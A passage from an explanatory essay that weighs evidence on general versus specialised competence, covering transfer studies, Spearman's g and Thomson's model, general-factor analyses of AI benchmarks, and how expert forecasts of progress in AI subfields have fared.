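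The theory fits the specialised view well if the elements are narrow, such as judging rectangles of a certain size. But an element could also be a method that is useful in many tasks, such as checking a sum by doing it backwards. The theory predicts little unless somebody says in advance what the elements are.

Many parents and teachers hope that learning chess or music will improve unrelated abilities, an effect called far transfer. Chess masters and expert musicians seem to be more intelligent on average than the general population, but intelligent people may be more likely to take up these activities and do well at them. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) reports three meta-analyses, which pool the results of many separate studies. Two covered children who had learned chess or music, and the third covered training in working memory, the ability to hold information in mind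 while using it. On average the trained children made small to moderate gains in intelligence, memory and school results.

The gains were smaller in the better experiments, however. If a study compares trained children with others who carry on as usual, the trained group may improve just because it is doing something new and getting more attention. An *active control group* makes the comparison fairer by doing some other engaging activity. The British Psychological Society's *No “far transfer”* reports that Sala and Gobet found little or no far transfer in the best-designed studies. The one robust effect was that working-memory training improved performance on other memory tasks, which is arguably near transfer. *Near and far transfer in cognitive training* pooled earlier meta-analyses, including some on video games and on games that involve physical exercise. It also found near transfer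 from working-memory training, but no far transfer from any of the programmes.

Researchers dispute the result for music. Sala and Gobet (2020) reported that musical training had no overall effect when they counted only studies with random assignment or active control groups. Bigand and Tillmann (2022) reanalysed the data in *Near and far transfer* and could not confirm that random assignment made a difference. They also argue that Sala and Gobet failed to separate near from far transfer and left out some near-transfer results for one set of studies but not the other. After correcting for this, they found a statistically significant effect. They still ask whether far transfer from music is large enough to matter in practice, and whether the training causes it.

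Together, these experiments are strong evidence that practising one demanding skill does not make people noticeably better at everything else. They are weaker evidence about how much of competence is general. A person's general abilities might matter a great deal at work and yet be hard to improve with chess lessons. The experiments also tested activities that few other tasks depend on, rather than skills like reading that many tasks require.

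### Know-how that instructions leave out

Written records cover almost everything that happens on a chessboard, but much less of what happens in most practical work. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy the TEA laser, a new device that produces pulses of light in carbon dioxide gas at atmospheric pressure. The people trying to copy it were trained physicists, and they had published descriptions from scientists who had already built one. Collins found that nobody succeeded by using written sources alone. Those who did succeed had been in touch with someone who had built a working laser, and even this didn't guarantee success.

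One difficulty was that a particular electrical lead had to be short. The first builders happened to arrange the parts in a way that kept it short, but they didn't realise that this mattered, so they had no reason to mention it. Visitors could copy the arrangement without knowing the reason either.

The physicists' grasp of general principles was not enough to make the laser work, but they could hardly have built it without those principles. Once somebody understood the problem with the lead, they could explain it in one sentence. The case supports Polanyi's claim that instructions leave a gap for the learner to close. It gives little reason to think that the gap is always wide, because a single missing detail can be enough to stop a machine from working.

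### What workers take with them to a new occupation

Experienced workers who change occupation would have to start almost from the beginning if competence were mostly specific to one occupation, but would lose very little if it were mostly general. The economists Christina Gathmann and Uta Schönberg studied this in 2010 with German employment records. They measured the distance between two occupations by comparing the tasks people perform in each.

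Gathmann and Schönberg found that workers tend to move to occupations with similar tasks, and make shorter moves as they gain experience. A worker's wage in the old job predicts the wage in the new one less well when the two jobs are less alike. Experience at particular tasks accounted for a large part of the growth in people's wages. These findings suggest that skills lose value as the new job differs more from the old one, as the theory of identical elements would predict. Yet Gathmann and Schönberg also concluded that skills are more portable than economists had thought, because many occupations have tasks in common.

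Their categories are broad, however. A negotiating skill that carries over from sales to property management, for example, would be wider than either occupation but much narrower than general intelligence. Wages are also an indirect measure of skill. Workers may move to a very different occupation because they had little success in the old one, and their pay can fall because they lose seniority rather than because they know less. Still, the records cover how ordinary people fare over years of paid work, which chess and laboratory studies cannot.

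### Physics problems and their principles

The best-known evidence that experts think in terms of general principles comes from physics. In 1981 Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser asked physics doctoral students and undergraduates who had taken a mechanics course to sort textbook problems by how they would solve them. The undergraduates mostly grouped the problems by the objects described, such as springs or sloping planes. The doctoral students grouped them by the physical law needed for the solution, so they might put a spring problem with a sloping-plane problem because both required the conservation of energy.

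This is a serious difficulty for the view that expertise consists only of narrow tricks, because experts organised their knowledge around the law of conservation of energy, which covers an enormous range of situations. But the undergraduates had also learned the law. They lacked the ability to see when it applied, which physicists acquire largely by working through many particular problems. Although the laws are general, the cues that bring them to mind may be numerous and specific, much as a chess player needs to recognise an open file before the advice about rooks is of any use.

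Knowing a principle also helps a student learn from examples. A student who knows the law has a reason to store the spring and the sloping plane together, and can learn more from each new problem than a student who sees only springs and slopes. Experts have many stored examples and beginners have few, but counting them wouldn't show how much the principle had helped the experts collect them.

Sorting problems is different from solving them, and a few laws cover most of mechanics. Physicists spent centuries finding those laws, and teachers choose problems that fit them neatly. Carpentry and nursing may have fewer principles that apply so widely, so the physics result may not hold for them.

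### Why people can learn new jobs quickly

Most people can learn to drive in a few dozen hours, and many new employees become useful within weeks. This speed would be hard to explain if every job required many entirely new skills. One possible explanation is that people rely on general ability and only have to learn the details of the job. Another is that they already have most of the specialised skills they need. Someone who has never driven, for example, has still spent years judging distances, reading signs and guessing what pedestrians will do.

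A third possibility is that a good learning method acquires even a very large stock of specific knowledge quickly. The CHREST program needs eight seconds to form a new chunk, so it would take about 670 hours to form 300,000 of them, while serious players practise for thousands of hours. People presumably forget some patterns and see many positions that teach them nothing new, so 670 hours is only a lower limit on the time a person would need.

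CHREST also builds up its whole store with a few simple learning procedures. They come from an older program, EPAM, which psychologists had used to simulate how people learn lists of words. A later version of EPAM simulated how one man trained himself to remember very long strings of digits. The most detailed model of specialised chess knowledge therefore relies on a fairly general learning method. This counts against Hanson's claim that learning itself is divided into hundreds of specific kinds, but doesn't refute it, because the programmers built the concepts of a piece and a square into CHREST, and the program only remembers positions and does not play. Learning to see the pieces or to plan an attack may need other methods.

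People also learn at very different speeds. In a study of Argentinian players that Chassy and Gobet cite, some took eight times as long as others to become masters. Better general abilities could explain the difference, but so could better teaching or an earlier start that gave some players more patterns to build on. Researchers can control what happens during an experiment, but every adult who takes part brings decades of earlier learning to it. They can't remove either that learning or the person's general ability to test the other alone.

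## Does a general factor in test scores show that a few abilities do most of the work?

Psychologists have also looked for general ability by giving many people many different tests and checking whether the same people do well on all of them. Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that they mostly do, even on tests as different as classics and telling musical pitches apart. He explained this by supposing that every score depends on one general ability, plus a specific ability that only that test needs. The *general factor*, which psychologists call g in people, is the single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the correlation between scores on different tests.

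### How psychologists extract a general factor

A correlation of 1 means that two sets of marks agree perfectly, and a correlation of 0 means that they have no linear relationship. The educational psychologist Godfrey Thomson (1951), in *The Factorial Analysis of Human Ability*, gives an invented example with six tests. Four of them correlate as follows:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
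| Test 1 | – | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Test 2 | 0.72 | – | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Test 3 | 0.63 | 0.56 | – | 0.42 |
| Test 4 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 | – |

We can reproduce this table from one number for each test. If the numbers are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their numbers. Each number is the test's *loading*, which is its correlation with the general factor. To extract a general factor from real scores, researchers find the loadings that most closely reproduce the table of correlations. Spearman checked for a single factor by taking four correlations and comparing two products, here 0.63 × 0.48 and 0.54 × 0.56. Both equal 0.3024, and if one factor explains the correlations, the products must match for every set of four tests.

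Many researchers instead calculate the *first principal component*, the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation between test-takers. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), it typically captures 40–60% of the variation in people.

All these figures describe differences between people. If everyone had an ability to the same degree, it couldn't produce any correlation, however many tasks depended on it. For example, nearly every adult can understand speech, and few jobs would be possible without it, but it explains little of why some adults do better than others. So the size of the general factor doesn't directly measure how much of a carpenter's competence is general.

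### Thomson's model without a general ability

Thomson showed that correlations like these can arise without any general ability, first using dice in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (Thomson, 1916). He used 145 dice to produce scores on ten imaginary tests. Of these dice, 109 counted towards one test each and the other 36 towards between two and five, so none affected more than half of the tests. He and his students threw all the dice 36 times, once for each of 36 imaginary boys. The scores passed Spearman's criterion for a general factor.

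Thomson chose that arrangement deliberately, but in later versions of the model each test's elements are chosen at random. These versions assume that the mind contains N elements, which vary independently of each other and by equal amounts from person to person. A test score is the sum of the elements the test uses. Test A uses a fraction p of the elements and test B uses a fraction q.

1. Test A uses pN elements and test B uses qN.
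2. Each of A's elements has a chance q of also being one of B's, so the two tests are expected to share pqN elements.
3. The variance of each score is proportional to the number of elements in it, and the covariance of the two scores is proportional to the number they share.
4. A correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the two variances. The expected correlation is therefore pqN / √(pN × qN), which simplifies to √(pq).

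If each test uses 500 elements drawn at random from 1,000, two tests share 250 on average, which gives a correlation of 250/500, or 0.5. The actual overlap typically differs from 250 by about eight elements, which changes the correlation by less than 0.02.

√(pq) equals √p × √q, so each test again has one number, and multiplying the numbers for two tests gives their correlation. The expected correlations therefore fit a single factor perfectly, whatever the fractions are. If the four tests in the table used 810, 640, 490 and 360 of 1,000 elements, they would produce exactly the correlations shown. Yet this model has no general ability. Being good at one element doesn't predict being good at any other, and if ten tests each used half of the elements, only about one element in 1,000 would be used in all ten. The first principal component of those ten tests would still capture 55% of the variation,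 which is within the usual range for people.

This is the basis for Hanson's remark that a general factor would appear even if the brain's modules varied independently. The algebra supports him, but it also limits how specialised the modules can be. If each element helped with only one test, tests would share no elements and their correlations would all be zero. When two tests use equal fractions of the elements, their correlation equals that fraction, so a typical correlation of 0.3 would require each element to serve about three tests in ten. Such elements are much narrower than general intelligence and much broader than the skill of keeping a stair bracket from twisting. Positive correlations between tests are therefore evidence against the most extreme version of the specialised-skills view, but not against Hanson's version, in which most tasks use many modules.

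Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, objects that Thomson has only cut general ability into pieces. Every element can contribute to any test, and the model assumes that some tests draw on more elements than others. That assumption plays the same role as the loadings on general ability in Spearman's model. The criticism is fair if the aim is to predict scores, since the two models make the same predictions. It matters less to someone who wants to build a mind, because building one general ability is a very different task from building a thousand independent elements. In 1916 Thomson himself warned against concluding that general ability is a fiction, and said only that Spearman's calculations couldn't settle whether it exists.

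### Abilities that help each other grow

A third explanation is *mutualism*, which van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues proposed in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006). They suggest that separate abilities become correlated because they help each other develop. For example, a child who reads well learns more words, and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier.

They borrowed their equation from models of how species affect each other's numbers. If xᵢ is the current level of ability i, its growth is

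dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ(xᵢ/Kᵢ) Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

Here aᵢ is the speed of growth, Kᵢ is the limit ability i would reach alone, and Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i. Growth stops when xᵢ = Kᵢ + ΣⱼMᵢⱼxⱼ, so the final level is the ability's own limit plus the help it gets from the others. If there are just two abilities, their limits vary independently and by the same amount across people, and each helps the other with a strength of 0.2, their final levels would correlate at about 0.38. With many abilities that all help each other, every pair would correlate positively and a general factor would appear, even though there was no general ability at the start.

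### What could distinguish the three accounts?

More tables of correlations won't settle whether the general factor reflects Spearman's single ability or Thomson's many elements. Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn revived Thomson's model in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (2009), and its follow-up, *Measuring mental capacity*, calls the model statistically indistinguishable from Spearman's. Even evidence that seems to favour a single ability may fit both models. Krakauer cites a finding that general factors from separate sets of tests correlate above 0.95. But if each test in two sets of 20 sampled a random half of Thomson's elements, the two sets' total scores would also correlate at about 0.95, because the total of many random samples comes close to the total of all the elements.

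Eysenck (1987) thought evidence from reaction times made Thomson's model unlikely, as Tredoux recounts. Pressing a button when a light comes on presumably uses few elements, so under the model it should hardly correlate with a demanding test. But a task that used 4% of the elements would still correlate at 0.14 with a test that used half of them, so only a clearly higher correlation would count against the model.

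Mutualism predicts that the general factor should become stronger with age, as abilities have more time to strengthen each other. *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013) tested this in 5,200 people aged two and a half to 90. The general factor grew slightly stronger up to about age ten, but most or all of the increase seemed to come from differences in the number of tests given at each age. The paper describes this as a failure to confirm mutualism, but warns that the investigation had important limitations.

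Training experiments are more informative because they change one ability directly. The best-designed ones found little or no far transfer (improvement in abilities unlike the one trained), so they provide no evidence that training raises a single general ability. This also counts somewhat against mutualism, which predicts that gains in one ability spread to others. But if one ability affects another with a strength of 0.2, a ten-point gain in the first would directly add only two points to the second, which a small study could easily miss. Chess lessons may also teach mostly chess patterns, in which case they would barely change either g or Thomson's shared elements.

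### General ability at work

Employers can use a general factor to choose staff without knowing what causes it. In *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter (1998) put the correlation between general mental ability and job performance at 0.51. The correlation was 0.48 for tests of job knowledge, which measure what a candidate knows about the job. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for, so general ability accounted for about 26% of the variation in job performance.

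The observed correlations are much lower. Schmidt and Hunter corrected them because supervisors' ratings are unreliable, and because a firm that hires only high scorers can't observe how low scorers would have done. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, Paul Sackett and colleagues (2022) argued that the second correction had often been far too large. Many of the studies had tested existing employees, whose scores, they thought, usually covered almost as wide a range as applicants' scores. Their revised estimates were 0.31 for general ability and 0.40 for job knowledge, or about 10% and 16% of the variation in job performance.

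In-Sue Oh, Huy Le and Philip Roth replied in 2023 that existing employees can also be a highly selected group, so leaving out the correction may make the estimates too low. In 2024, Sackett and another group of colleagues reported a still lower figure of 0.22 for general ability, after pooling studies from this century that covered about 40,000 workers. Researchers still disagree about the right correction, but 0.51 no longer looks like a safe estimate.

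The higher figure for job knowledge seems to favour the specialised view. But Hunter found in the 1980s that general ability predicts performance largely because more able workers learn more about their jobs. A job-knowledge test therefore partly measures the effects of general ability, along with those of experience and effort. These tests also make sense only for people who have had a chance to learn the job. Together, the studies suggest that what workers know about a job matters a lot, and that some people learn it faster than others. They can't show whether the faster learners have one better ability or many slightly better elements.

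### A general factor in AI models

Researchers have applied the same statistics to AI by treating models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. Krakauer collected scores for 39 language models released from 2019 to 2025, 19 of which had complete results on five main benchmarks. Kearns (2026) used a public leaderboard in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) also include such analyses, and Krakauer cites an earlier one by Ilić and Gignac. The research organisation Epoch AI published another in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*.

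| Analysis | What it covered | Share of variation captured by the first factor |
|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| Kearns | 19 tasks from one large benchmark | 72% of the variation that the tasks share |
| *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* | A dataset called WILD | Almost 70% |
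| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 benchmarks | 66% |
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks created since 2023, models with at least eight scores | About half |

The methods differ, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but most are higher than the usual figure for people. Epoch AI relies on this pattern for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. When the same models are tested on two benchmarks, their scores show which is harder, and a model gets a higher index score by doing better on harder benchmarks. The index can therefore compare models released years apart, even when the newer ones get nearly full marks on the older benchmarks. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and it is almost as high for benchmarks from different fields (0.68) as for those from the same field (0.79).

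The index is useful for ranking models, but its units have no fixed meaning. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares it to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in ability as going from 85 to 100. A single scale also works badly when it includes people, because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* tries four dimensions for that reason.

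Even among AI models, one dimension may not be enough to explain differences in test scores. Epoch AI found a second component, of borderline significance. Models that score high on it do relatively well on tasks that require acting on a computer and relatively badly on vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models score highest, hence the component's name, "Claudiness". Krakauer found that the first component captured 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among later models built to reason at length before answering. The second figure comes from four models, so it could easily be due to chance.

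### Computing power, data or a shared principle?

Unlike human test-takers, AI models have been trained with more and more computing power and data as developers spend more on them. The additional text contains more law as well as more chemistry, so scores in both subjects would improve even if they had no skill in common. Suppose that every subject needs its own training data, and that a developer's total budget accounts for three quarters of the variation in each score, with the rest independent across subjects. Scores in any two subjects would then correlate at 0.75, and the first principal component of ten subjects would capture about 78% of the variation, much as in the real data.

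Epoch AI warns that computing power and release date strongly affect its correlations, since models released years apart differ on almost any task. Krakauer removed the average improvement over time from each benchmark, which reduced the share of variation captured by the first component from 90% to 77%. Kearns controlled for model size, measured by number of parameters, and the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. A substantial general factor remains in both cases. But release date and size are imperfect measures of the resources used to build a model, since two companies can release models in the same month after spending very different amounts on data.

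Corrections like these can also remove too much. If extra computing power improves models by raising their general ability, subtracting the effect of size subtracts part of that ability. The result also depends on the scoring scale. When Kearns rescaled the scores to allow for lucky guesses and for the ceiling at full marks, the dominant factor split into two, which accounted for about 41% and 37% of the shared variation. This happened whether or not the analysis included model size, so one factor may dominate partly because of how benchmarks are scored.

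Epoch AI calls the two main possibilities "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the contingent case, each ability needs separate work, but developers pay for all of them because customers want them all. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent case, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. It considers the heavy spending on specialised training data stronger but inconclusive evidence.

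Benchmark scores would rise together in either case, but the cost of adapting AI to new jobs would be very different. In the contingent case, AI could keep improving at many jobs at once for as long as investors paid for the training, but it would improve little at a job nobody had paid to train it for. Epoch AI suggests testing this by checking whether scores on an unusual benchmark that no model has been trained on still follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual.

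## What did estimates of progress in AI subfields predict, and how have they fared?

If each ability needs its own research, the pace of progress on each one should be a good guide to how soon machines will match people. To measure that pace, Robin Hanson asked about 15 experts between 2012 and 2017 how far their own subfield had come. A subfield is a branch of AI research with its own problems, such as machine translation or robotic grasping. Most of the answers implied that human-level AI was centuries away. Some of those subfields have since changed greatly, so his survey is a useful test of the specialised view.

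### Hanson's question

In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson guessed that the areas of AI he knew best had covered 5–10% of the distance to human-level ability in twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration. A few veterans at a 2012 conference he attended on reasoning with probabilities roughly agreed. The most impressive demonstration there was a program that wrote sentences about simple videos. Human judges decided that 26.7% of its sentences were true of the video and 7.9% described something important in it, which Hanson called "pretty impressive" for such a hard problem.

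Hanson then asked experts he met at talks and workshops. Each estimated how far the subfield had moved in twenty years, as a share of its initial distance from human level. He also asked whether progress was speeding up. He wanted them to judge the subfield as researchers had conceived it twenty years earlier, because anyone looking back can define an area in which progress has been great.

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* turns such answers into dates by assuming a constant rate. In 2012 Melanie Mitchell estimated that research on analogical reasoning had covered 5% of the distance in twenty years. At that rate the whole distance takes 20 / 0.05 = 400 years. Counting from 1992, that gives a date of 2392, which is 372 years after 2020. AI Impacts reports the same figure as the median for the whole survey.

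The table applies this method to several of the answers. The last column shows how much of the distance each subfield would have covered by 2026 at a constant rate.

| Subfield | Expert and year of answer | Share covered in 20 years | Date of human level | Share covered by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language processing | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | 2093 | 33% |
| Language | Henry Kautz, 2016 | 10% | 2196 | 15% |
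| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan, 2012 | 10% | 2192 | 17% |
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | 2392 | 8.5% |
| Early human vision | Timothy Meese, 2014 | 5% | 2394 | 8% |
| Robotics | Jeff Legault, 2016 | 5% | 2396 | 7.5% |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Under 1% | After 3990 | Under 2% |
| Explanations that people can understand | Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Under 0.5% | After 5990 | Under 1% |

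For constraint satisfaction, by contrast, two experts said that machines had already reached or passed human level twenty years earlier. Constraint satisfaction means finding values that meet a set of conditions, as in drawing up a timetable.

The table in AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) lists four experts who saw progress speeding up, but the summary above it mentions only one, in the slowest subfield. AI Impacts' page on fractional progress also lists four, along with three who saw a steady rate, two who saw slowing and six with no recorded answer. The summary probably dates from 2014, when only Dollar had reported acceleration. The other three answered in 2015 and 2016, and all placed the acceleration within the previous five years, when deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, was spreading through AI research. So there was already some reason to doubt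 a constant rate before Hanson had finished collecting answers.

The sample is also weak. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, listed the survey among those whose organisers hadn't selected participants by any objective criterion. Grace (2015) pointed out in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* that Hanson asked his question in conversation and that the answers agreed with his own view, so he may have encouraged modest estimates.

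### A larger survey with shorter answers

In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. As in Hanson's survey, some respondents estimated how much of the distance to human level their area had covered since they began working in it. AI Impacts extrapolated from 107 of these answers and got a median of 36 years from 2020 to reach human level, about a tenth of the figure from Hanson's.

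Hanson suggested that the difference might be due to experience, since he had asked only people with at least twenty years in their field. AI Impacts checked:

| Time in the subfield | Answers | Median years from 2020 to human level |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 years | 69 | 24 |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 |
| At least 20 years | 8 | 142 |

Experience seems to explain part of the gap, although there are only eight answers. Veterans aren't necessarily better judges, though. Suppose that a subfield covered 2% of the distance in fifteen years and then another 10% in five. A researcher who saw all twenty years would calculate an average of 0.6% a year and expect the remaining 88% to take 147 years. A colleague who arrived for the last five would calculate 2% a year and expect it to take 44. They agree about what happened and differ only in whether they count the slow period. AI Impacts also mentions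 the possibility that newcomers overestimate the importance of recent progress.

### Why Hanson trusts the veterans

In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson argued that people become overconfident when they think abstractly, because they rely on simple theories and leave out messy details. Many people expect to have a happy marriage, for example, but are much less sure that a particular relationship will go well next week. Similarly, a researcher who has worked on one set of problems for twenty years knows which remain unsolved, but is more likely to guess when asked about AI in general. Hanson also thought respondents' answers about AI in general were inconsistent, since they expected machines to take over all jobs much later than machines could do everything better and more cheaply.

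He is right about the inconsistency, but the 2016 survey doesn't show the difference between close-up and abstract judgements that his argument predicts. When researchers were asked directly when machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, their median answer to one version of the question was 40 years. That is 36 years from 2020, the same figure AI Impacts had extrapolated from the close-up estimates. Grace and colleagues also found that seniority didn't predict answers to the direct question. So veterans were not generally more pessimistic about AI progress, which makes it more likely that their longer extrapolations came from the slow progress they had seen.

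What a veteran knows about the obstacles is also mostly why the methods tried so far have failed, and a new method may meet different obstacles. Hanson accepted this in the interview, saying that past experience would stop being relevant if the kinds of problems and tools changed.

### What the arithmetic assumes

If human-level ability in a subfield requires thousands of insights of similar size, as Hanson supposes, an expert can sensibly say that researchers have found 5% of them. But if one missing method accounts for most of the difficulty, the subfield may stay near 5% until somebody finds it and approach 100% soon afterwards. The extrapolation therefore assumes much of what Hanson wanted to show. One of the possible explanations Grace listed is that the question is hopelessly hard and the answers mean nothing.

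Another assumption is that progress continues at the same rate. Suppose instead that the yearly rate doubles every five years. Total progress in the t years after 1992 is then proportional to 2^(t/5) − 1.

1. By 2012, t is 20, and the formula gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15. This corresponds to 5% of the distance.
2. The whole distance is twenty times as much, or 300.
3. Human level therefore arrives when 2^(t/5) = 301, which gives t ≈ 41, or about 2033.

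The same answer of 5% gives a date of 2392 if the rate of progress is constant, and 2051 if the rate doubles every ten years. If the rate doubled every five years, more than half of the progress between 1992 and 2012 would have come in the last five years, and we might expect an expert to notice. Mitchell and Shanahan reported no noticeable acceleration. Grace suggests that researchers may not think of steady exponential growth as acceleration, in which case their answers would be consistent with a rising rate.

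Growth in computing power is a separate argument against the 372-year estimate. In the two decades before Hanson's survey, the computing power available to AI researchers grew roughly a thousandfold. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of about 10^56 over 372 years. A more careful calculation, which treats economic growth and the falling price of computing separately, gives 10^53. The language model GPT-3 took about 10^23 arithmetic operations to train. With 10^53 times as much computing power, human-level AI would arrive when developers could use about 10^76 operations on a single model. Ordinary computers couldn't perform that many even with all the sunlight that has ever reached the Earth. Evolution produced human intelligence with vastly less computation, so the extrapolation must overstate how much is needed.

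This is a strong objection to the longest estimate, but a weaker one to shorter estimates. The same calculation for 142 years gives about 10^43 operations, which is extremely high but not absurd. The objection also assumes that computing power can replace missing ideas. Someone who thinks AI needs thousands of separately designed modules can reply that no amount of hardware would supply them. Hanson has sometimes measured the remaining distance in doublings of the world economy rather than in years, which makes clear that he expects AI to need enormous further growth in resources.

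AI Impacts also had to assume that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. Hanson thinks a broadly capable system probably needs human-level ability in most subfields, and would therefore take longer. Grace, however, raises the possibility that a few fast-growing subfields will produce the whole range of human skills. They disagree about whether subfields can share methods. If subfields can, a slow subfield's past progress is a poor guide to its future, because a method developed elsewhere may speed it up.

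### How the dated forecasts turned out

The 2016 survey also produced forecasts that are much easier to check. Grace and colleagues asked when each of 32 tasks would become feasible for AI, such as folding laundry as well and as fast as a clothing store employee. They counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it in less than a year. For 20 of the 32 tasks, the combined answers gave at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years.

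Levermore (2023), in a blog post for AI Impacts, judged which of the tasks AI had managed by February 2023. To allow laboratories a year to build the systems, he compared the results with the number of tasks the researchers had expected to be feasible within 5.5 years of the survey. He estimated that number at about nine, and judged that AI had managed ten.

| | Done by February 2023 | Not done |
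|---|---|---|
| **Even odds or better within 5.5 years** | Grouping unfamiliar objects; sorting very long lists; answering simple factual questions; winning at poker | StarCraft; Angry Birds; beating novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' training; folding laundry |
| **Less than even odds** | Filming a scene from a new angle; transcribing speech; writing simple Python code; answering open-ended factual questions; answering questions with no definite answer; explaining moves in a game | The other 18 tasks |

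The total was almost right because errors in opposite directions nearly cancelled. Six tasks became feasible earlier than the researchers expected, most of them involving language or code. Of the four that came late, three were games and the other was laundry. Levermore also calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 0 for perfect forecasts and 0.25 for someone who always answers 50%. The researchers scored 0.21, only a little better than always answering 50%. When he shuffled their forecasts among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31, so the researchers had some idea of which tasks were easier.

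In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the writer Scott Alexander agreed with Levermore about all ten tasks and added an eleventh, writing a good essay for a high-school history class, which he dated to 2023, as the researchers had predicted. He also compared the 2016 forecasts with those of a mostly new group of researchers who answered the same questions in the summer of 2022. The later group did not expect a program to win at poker until 2027, though one had already beaten a champion in 2019. They expected five other tasks to take between four and ten years, but ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey, could do all five. The correlation between how soon they expected a task and how soon it happened was only 0.1 to 0.2.

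Alexander suspects that respondents give whatever number of years sounds reasonable for a moderately difficult task, regardless of when they are asked. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical forecast date moved three years later. The apparent accuracy of the 2016 forecasts may therefore owe much to luck. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), however, respondents gave earlier dates than the 2022 group for most of the 32 tasks.

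If AI researchers find it this hard to predict which tasks AI will do first, Hanson's subfield experts may have been no better at judging how far their subfields had to go.

### The record of each subfield

Progress in language has far exceeded the forecasts. At a constant rate, it would have covered between 15% and 33% of the distance to human level by 2026. But by 2023, language models could already answer open-ended questions and write working programs, and it would be hard to deny that they can now do some tasks that Levermore still marked as out of reach, such as writing essays and translating at an amateur level. In a poll of 103 AI researchers in October 2026, described in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% thought that AGI already existed, defined as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained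 person. Another 24.3% expected it within two years. The poll is small, and 52.4% thought that reaching AGI would take a fundamental discovery, but those who gave the more optimistic answers could hardly have believed that language was only a third of the way to human level.

AI has also progressed quickly in mathematics, which was not on Hanson's list. The 2016 respondents didn't expect AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates, until about 2050. By 2025, according to the forum post *hurtling through 2026*, AI models had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, although all of them failed its sixth problem. The Olympiad is for school pupils, so this doesn't settle the Putnam forecast, but it makes 2050 look much too late.

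The estimates implied that analogical reasoning should have reached 8.5%. In the early 1990s Mitchell worked on Copycat, a program that solved letter-string puzzles such as "if *abc* becomes *abd*, what should *ijk* become?" Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmark poses similar problems with coloured grids, and the best models now solve about 98% of its first version, according to the ARC Prize Foundation. This is a very large advance on such puzzles, but it is weaker evidence about the analogies people draw in ordinary life, where nobody has picked out the relevant features beforehand.

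Knowledge representation has made far more progress than the 17% its forecast implied if we count what programs can do, but it may have made very little if we count only progress on its original plan. Its researchers wanted to write facts and rules in a formal language, so that a program could draw sensible conclusions from them. One of the 2016 tasks included the question of what it means if the lights dim when someone turns on the microwave, which takes the sort of everyday knowledge they hoped to capture. Levermore and Alexander both judged that AI could answer such questions, but language models learned to do so from text, without anybody writing down the rules. It is unclear whether Hanson's instruction to use the older conception of a subfield also covers the older method.

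Explanation raises a different difficulty, because a clear explanation may still be false. In 2017, Husfeldt thought that research on explanations people could understand had covered less than 0.5% of the distance, yet in 2023 Levermore judged that AI could explain its moves in a game clearly to a layman. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 40% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that users in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for an AI system's choices, and 20% thought it likely or very likely.

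Vision has also progressed faster than the 8% in the table implied, although that figure is a poor baseline because Meese studies human rather than machine vision. In 2012 Hanson was impressed by a program whose sentences about simple videos were mostly wrong, whereas ordinary chatbots can now describe photographs and videos in detail. But in early 2023 Levermore judged that AI still couldn't recognise an animal such as a platypus in the wild as reliably as a person could after seeing one labelled picture. Epoch AI found that some otherwise strong models do relatively badly on vision, which also suggests that vision has lagged behind language.

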